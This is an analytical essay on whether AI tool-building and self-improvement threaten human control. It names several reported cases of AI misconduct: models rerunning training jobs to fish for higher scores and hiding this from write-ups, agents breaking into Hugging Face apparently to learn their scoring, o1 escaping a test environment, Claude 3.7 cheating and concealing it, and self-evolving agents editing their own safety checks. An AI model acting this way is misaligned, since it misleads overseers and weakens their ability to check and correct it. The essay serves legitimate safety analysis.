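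That affects whether building a tool is worthwhile. Suppose an agent produces one unit a day and has 40 days left. It could build a tool that takes ten days to build, and it expects the tool to raise its output by half, as it did on earlier work. Building it should then give 45 units instead of 40. But if the tool raises output on new work by only a fifth, the agent will end up with 36.

Piao and colleagues also tried having the agent keep only a guide to writing skills. For each task, the agent writes a new skill from the guide and throws it away afterwards. This method beat the best existing one on all six sets of tasks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. It could also check its output and retry once, which the others couldn't, so the guide may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an agent can get better at making tools without building up a collection of them.

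### Inventing a training method

The tools most relevant to capability growth are methods for making better AI systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether models could invent one. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

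Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. In a comparison at similar training times, the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent, and even this seems to have come from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

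People asked for this work, so it is a test of ability, but we can also learn something about goals from the repeated runs. Repeating a run wastes GPU time if the agent's goal is a better training method, but it may be the most efficient method available if the goal is a high score. *ImportAI 449* describes a similar problem in an earlier test, in which agents had to train small language models to do well on a benchmark and some trained them on the benchmark's own questions. The best agent in that test scored 23.2 per cent, against 51.1 per cent for human teams. An agent rewarded for results can pursue better technology in earnest and still not produce the technology that people wanted.

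Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper during training, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble implementing an idea they knew, as well as coming up with new ones. Owen and Bye still note that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

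### Unable, not inclined, or better off without?

An agent that doesn't build a better tool may be unable to, may not be inclined to, or may have nothing to gain. Each explanation fits some of the evidence. Sol and Fable 5 were trying to invent a better training method, so inability is the obvious reason for their failure. GPT-5 could write tools for websites but gained almost nothing from them. The coding agents that settled for a good-enough circle packing could have done better but weren't inclined to.

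Other cases are harder to classify. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 could build automatic production lines when Hopkins and colleagues set them that task, but mostly didn't try in the open-ended game. They may have lacked the inclination, or they may have been less able to do it there, because they had to make the parts that the set tasks provided. The models that wrote no helper functions were certainly able to, but they may have had little to gain from them in only 64 steps.

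An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same job to the same agent under different conditions. Suppose an agent runs a simulated workshop and has to make as many units as possible. It makes one unit per step, or it can first spend ten steps building a machine that makes it one and a half times as fast. Some runs last 100 steps, which is long enough for the machine to be worth building, as in the investment model. Others last only 20, and building it would reduce output from 20 units to 15. The agent knows which kind of run it is in. There would be four versions of the job:

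| Version | What the agent has | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Only the ordinary workshop | Output without the machine |
| Machine supplied | A finished machine from the start | Whether the machine helps this agent |
| Machine requested | An instruction to build the machine | Whether the agent can build it |
| Free choice | An instruction to make units, with the machine as one of many possible projects | Whether the agent builds it unasked |

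If the agent makes no more units with a finished machine than without one, it has nothing to gain from building it. If the finished machine helps but the agent can't build one when asked, it lacks the ability. If the agent can build the machine and would make more units over a long run by doing so, but doesn't when free to choose, neither lack of ability nor lack of benefit explains its choice.

Even then, an agent that doesn't build the machine may have overlooked the opportunity. The researchers could repeat the free-choice version with one extra sentence that states how long the machine takes to build and how much faster it is. If the agent still doesn't build it, it isn't inclined to. If it now does, it had earlier failed to notice the opportunity, and noticing is the step where Bostrom relies on intelligence.

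The short runs matter as much as the long ones because an agent that builds the machine even with only 20 steps left isn't building it as a means to more units. It may have picked up a habit of building things in training, or it may take the machine's presence in the game as a hint to build it.

The workshop should also be unfamiliar, with invented materials and rules, so that the agent can't follow advice people have written about a game like Factorio. The instructions should avoid words such as "improve" and "optimise". Because the thesis is about a wide range of final goals, the researchers would also need to vary the goal. One agent might have to make as many units as possible, another to use as little material as possible, and another to deliver exactly 80 units by step 100, which it can do without the machine. Bostrom's thesis would gain real support if agents with many different goals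 built the machine without being told to when it served those goals, and left it alone when it didn't.

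## When would tool-building by AI systems threaten human control?

An agent that built the workshop machine without being told to would be evidence for Bostrom's thesis but no danger to anyone. The researchers could look at the machine, tell the agent to take it apart, and switch the agent off if it carried on. *Human control* consists of these abilities: people can see what an AI system is doing, correct it and stop it. Better tools could end that control in four steps:

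1. The system becomes more capable, through its tools or through changes to itself.
2. Its capabilities grow faster than people's ability to check them.
3. Its goals conflict with those of the people overseeing it.
4. It acts on the conflict, and they can't stop it.

A capable system that people can check is useful, and a system with bad goals but poor tools mostly causes minor problems. Reliably preventing any one of the steps would therefore prevent this kind of disaster.

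### Are capabilities growing?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, performance data on released and unreleased models, and figures on computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

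The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Hardly anyone would notice a speedup of 1.1 times, while at 2.9 times a year's progress would take about four months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this.

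Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

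How much this matters depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose a generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The next ones take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so the whole infinite series fits into a year. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes six months. Cotra notes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

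METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, they did much worse than people had. Capabilities are clearly growing, but less clearly in the open-ended research that would keep the process going by itself. People also asked for this work, so the acceleration shows what happens when developers use AI to pursue better technology, not that AI systems pursue it themselves.

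### Can people still check them?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is saturation, where models score too close to the maximum for a test to be of much use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's document, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

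Goals are harder to measure than abilities. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Anthropic's argument, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that its models pose little risk depends heavily on such checks. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company could probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment. The report lists as limitations that models might have more hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and might realise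 more often that someone is testing them. If a model had built tools in secret, that would cast doubt on several of the claims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

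This is the most worrying evidence about the four steps, even though the verdict was "low". If AI systems are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, then every improvement in their tools weakens the reason to think they are safe. Sixteen days later, METR published its estimate of the doubled pace of progress.

Tools for checking and correcting AI systems can improve too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, and gave each one a known failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks, each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model with it for about half an hour. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They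 also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, did worse.

If this kind of work keeps pace with capabilities, checking need not fall behind. But the automated researchers had a score to improve because people had already worked out how to measure those failures. Nobody has a comparable score for a hidden intention to escape control. AI seems to speed up work most where success is easy to measure, which favours building capable systems over finding out what goals they have.

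### How badly could goals conflict?

A small conflict between an AI system's goals and its overseers' is almost inevitable. As Thorstad notes, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument that humans would lose control depends on a conflict large enough that the system would accept terrible consequences for people.

Developers can create conflicts by rewarding the wrong thing. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model at the time, whether it would do this, and it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.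 He thinks that systems which understand instructions this well are much less likely to exploit a badly worded one, and that the best-known examples of misalignment depend on very simple systems.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models know what people would object to, but weaker evidence of what they do when they could get a higher score. Fable 5 knew that its repeated training runs were only a way to get a higher score, and it ran them anyway. That conflict was real but small. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) takes a similar view of language models in general, calling most of them "pretty well aligned" but remaining very worried about future ones.

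Some AI systems have also acted on such conflicts. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, and METR found that many of them had worked together, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. But wanting to know a score is very different from wanting to control the world, and Thorstad's main objection concerns the gap between the two.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

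Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine as instrumental convergence: that something is *useful* for a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents *pursue* it, and that they pursue it *to a catastrophic degree*, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, and he pursues it to some extent, since he wants his employer to pay him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would be useful, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people would find it unappealing.

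Better technology can be treated the same way. Faster chips would be useful to an AI system that plans deliveries. The system might pursue better technology by writing itself a faster route-finding program. To pursue it to a catastrophic degree, it would have to do something like permanently take over the world's chip factories and power stations. The investment model supports the claim that better tools are often useful, and Claude's research in Factorio is weak evidence that some agents pursue them, but neither gives us a reason to expect the delivery system to pursue them to a catastrophic degree.

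We can put the difference in a simple form. Let G be how much the system would gain from the technology, H the harm to people, and w how much the system cares about each unit of harm. It will go ahead only if

G > w × H.

Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could make this true when H is the loss of human control. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to some kinds of disempowerment, so w is too small. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm, so G is too large. Suppose the delivery system counts disempowering humanity as a harm of a million units. If perfect deliveries everywhere would be worth only 1,000 units, it will leave the power stations alone. But if each extra delivery is worth one unit and it could make an unlimited number, G may eventually exceed a million.

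### Replies to Thorstad

Bostrom's singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, is the natural counterexample. It has an enormous future and nobody can stop it, so if its goal is open-ended, G can be larger than almost any harm.

But the singleton case doesn't fully answer the bank-robbery example, because Thorstad already supposes that he could get away with the robbery. Removing the police wouldn't make an honest person want to rob a bank. And if the singleton is an AI system, people have already lost control. The case shows what such a system might do with its power, but not why an AI system that people can still switch off would try to gain that much power.

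Joe Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad sets it out, tries to cover that gap. Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

- people will be able to build powerful AI agents;
- they will have strong incentives to do so;
- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
- some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and
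- this will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's defenders can reply that Thorstad's claim about catastrophic pursuit concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's argument requires only some, enough to overwhelm everyone else's defences. Banks similarly have vaults because a few people will rob a bank, even though most never will. Software makes it easier to reach enough faulty agents, since a company may run a million copies of one model, all with the same fault. This seems a fair reply to any argument based on what most agents would do. But Carlsmith's defenders still need a reason to expect at least a few systems with very large faults, and Thorstad thinks the known examples don't provide one.

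In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI system may want power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone. States also seek power, and most don't wipe out their neighbours. But states restrain one another partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength, and people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI system. Cappelen and colleagues also consider risks over thousands of years, over which even states could cause a catastrophe.

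They add that the way people treat AI systems could matter, since a system may have more reason to resist if developers constantly destroy systems and replace them with better ones. Similarly, in the investment model, a system that expected its developers to replace it had reason to take more risks.

Other AI systems could provide the deterrence that people can't. Suppose three in ten advanced systems are aligned. If only one advanced system exists, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many exist and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might secure roughly 30 per cent of the resources, which most people would prefer to a 30 per cent chance of everything. Cappelen and colleagues offer this kind of calculation as a starting point, but note that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that aligned systems might be less capable than the others, and that the misaligned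 ones might still be able to destroy humanity easily.

### Companies that hand over their decisions

The four steps describe an agent that builds up its capabilities for its own ends. People could also lose control because companies keep giving AI systems more to do, even if no AI system wants power.

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way a world with many AI systems could go wrong, which he called the *production web*. Companies automate their management because automated companies make decisions faster and earn more. They increasingly buy from and sell to one another, until people can no longer follow what the network is doing or why. By the time people realise that its aims are harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. This can happen without any company planning it, because each one adopts a better tool for running its business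 and its competitors have to do the same.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the idea from the economy to culture and government. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, the institutions may become less responsive to people, even if the law stays the same. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies use their profits from automation to influence the laws about it.

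Cappelen and colleagues discuss a distinction between *decisive* risks, which happen all at once, and *accumulative* ones, which build up over time. Accumulative risks are hard to address by forbidding dangerous actions, because no single action is very dangerous. A firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers hasn't done anything alarming, but the more people use AI across the economy, the harder it becomes to stop using it.

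The argument for this route is stronger because it doesn't depend on what AI systems want. People already have the motives it requires, as the pressure to turn AI tools into agents shows. Its weakest point is the assumption that people would fail to respond for a long time. They would still own companies and vote in elections while losing influence, and governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies. Both works argue that such responses will become harder, but mainly by reasoning about incentives, not by measuring how much influence people have already lost.

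### Tools that accumulate

People could also gradually lose control of a single AI system. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) study agents that improve themselves from one session to the next and decide when and what to change, without a person approving each step. These agents may change their model, memory, tools or the structure that connects them.

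Lin and colleagues describe a *capability ratchet*, in which later versions of an agent keep a dangerous tool once it has entered the agent's library and proved useful. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers writes a script to restart them, and stores a password in the script so that the agent doesn't have to ask for permission. The script works well, and over the next year the agent writes 50 others that use it. The company then decides that a person must confirm every restart. This would break all 51 scripts, so a manager exempts them.

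The ratchet is somewhat easier to reverse than Lin and colleagues suggest. They accept that people can undo changes to text much more easily than changes to a model's parameters. A script is also easy to undo, since anyone with access can delete it. In the example, the company keeps the script because deleting it would be inconvenient. But that inconvenience may be enough to keep it in place, since few people remove a tool their work depends on to avoid a danger they haven't seen.

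An agent may be able to change its own safety checks. If the confirmation step is part of the agent's code, and the agent can rewrite that code to raise its score, the step is just something that slows it down. Lin and colleagues call this *optimizer-optimizee collapse*, because the system doing the improving is also the one being improved, including the parts meant to restrain it. They divided such systems into five parts and their development into five stages, and judged that 17 of the 25 combinations faced critical threats with no effective defence.

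They also ran 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-improvement. They report that all 40 planted changes persisted and that the framework's security scanner blocked one attack. These figures seem inconsistent if they describe the same attacks, but either way the scanner blocked at most one. The attacks show that a harmful change can last once it is in the system, wherever it came from. They don't show that an agent left to itself would drift in a harmful direction, because outsiders planted these changes.

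The routes could also combine, since a company under pressure from competitors is more likely to make the exception for the script.

| Route | What keeps the tools improving | How people lose control | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent builds capability for its own ends | The agent's goals | They can't see or stop what it does | Limited goals, reliable checks, capable rivals |
| Companies hand over decisions | Competition | They can't afford to take the decisions back | Rules that bind every competitor |
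| Self-made tools accumulate | Each useful tool stays | They drop checks that get in the way | Checks that the agent can't change |

### Is AI still only a tool?

Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that it is a mistake to describe AI systems as agents, because agents act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on their own behaviour, which machines currently can't do. Margaryan adds that calling AI a competitor or a collaborator hides the people who design and control it, and prefers to describe it as an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human direction and serve human purposes.

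*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposing case. It argues that developers can't get an obedient tool just by wanting one, because they grow AI systems through training instead of designing each behaviour. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. The page mentions OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid this.

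Part of the disagreement is about words. In the broad sense, a system can be an agent without reflecting on itself, and it can still be somebody's tool, as a company is. One can accept Margaryan's recommendation about who should be in charge without accepting the definition. But calling AI a tool doesn't keep it under control. The server agent in the example was always the company's tool, and the production web is made up entirely of tools that somebody bought. Margaryan also warns that people may depend too much on AI and lose some of their autonomy, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

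In the examples, o1 and Claude 3.7 chose means that nobody had approved. That is enough to create a problem for the people in charge, although the examples don't show that either system had final goals of its own.

### Limiting goals and time

The most direct way to weaken an agent's reasons for building tools is to give it a goal it can complete and a short time to complete it. In the investment model, an agent with either limit often had no reason to build a better tool. Such an agent also has less to gain from hiding its tools or resisting shutdown.

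Limiting agents to short jobs is harder than it looks, because people want to give them long ones. The results of short jobs can also accumulate. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each work for an hour and save their scripts in a shared library. None of them plans more than an hour ahead, but the next copy starts with the results of 1,000 hours' work. Developers would have to limit the library as well as each agent, perhaps by emptying it after every job.

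In Piao and colleagues' tests, throwaway skills worked better than ones that the agent kept revising. If that holds more generally, developers could prevent tools from accumulating without making their agents much worse. Companies could still hand over decisions to AI systems, though, because a system can make many important decisions over many short jobs.

### Approving new tools

A person could instead approve each new tool before an agent uses it. This would keep people informed about what the agent can do. An agent that needed approval for every change wouldn't be self-evolving in Lin and colleagues' sense.

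The number of tools makes them difficult to review. The four Google DeepMind agents that beat Minecraft wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours, or about one every 35 seconds. At five minutes per program, a person would need 232 hours to read them all. Even reading every program may not be enough. The language model that judged skills in Piao and colleagues' study was poor at predicting what a single edit would do, and a program that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with another.

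It would be more realistic to let agents write programs for immediate use, but require approval for any that they save for later or that use passwords, connect to the internet or start other agents. The approval system has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it. Even then, companies would be tempted to drop the requirement, because it slows their agents down while competitors' agents keep working. Approval is therefore better at slowing the build-up of tools within one company than at withstanding competition between companies, unless the law requires it of all of them.

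### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and the overall pace of development. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

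The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also disclosed a delay in training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

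Usefully, a fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build each generation of models with help from the previous one, and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 114 days, a minor delay. If better AI researchers cut the 100 days to ten, the company could build 36 generations in a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and only three with a 90-day wait.

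The real effect would be smaller, because the company's staff and its older models can keep working during the wait. The wait is useful only if people use it to learn something that would make them stop. Two weeks may be long enough to run existing tests, but not to invent tests for hidden goals. The proposal therefore helps people check new models, but doesn't by itself improve the models' goals.

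Critics think the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Waits of 14 days each would then add up to only 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days each would add up to between 12 and 18 months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that even the longer waits wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Since the United States isn't that far ahead of China, Lifland thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI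 first.

The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to learn to check and align these systems. If it takes a year or two, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation could make a large difference. If it takes ten years, the wait mainly gives people more time to notice that they need a stronger measure.

Tool-building creates another gap. Anthropic's commitment covers research with each new model that advances the frontier, for the first 14 days after training. No new waiting period starts when an older model becomes more capable by writing better software for itself or learning to direct a thousand copies more efficiently. Omohundro saw a similar loophole in forbidding a system to change its own code. To cover this case, the rule would have to start a waiting period when a system's measured capabilities rise by a certain amount, whatever the cause. It would then depend on the measurements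 that METR is finding harder to make.
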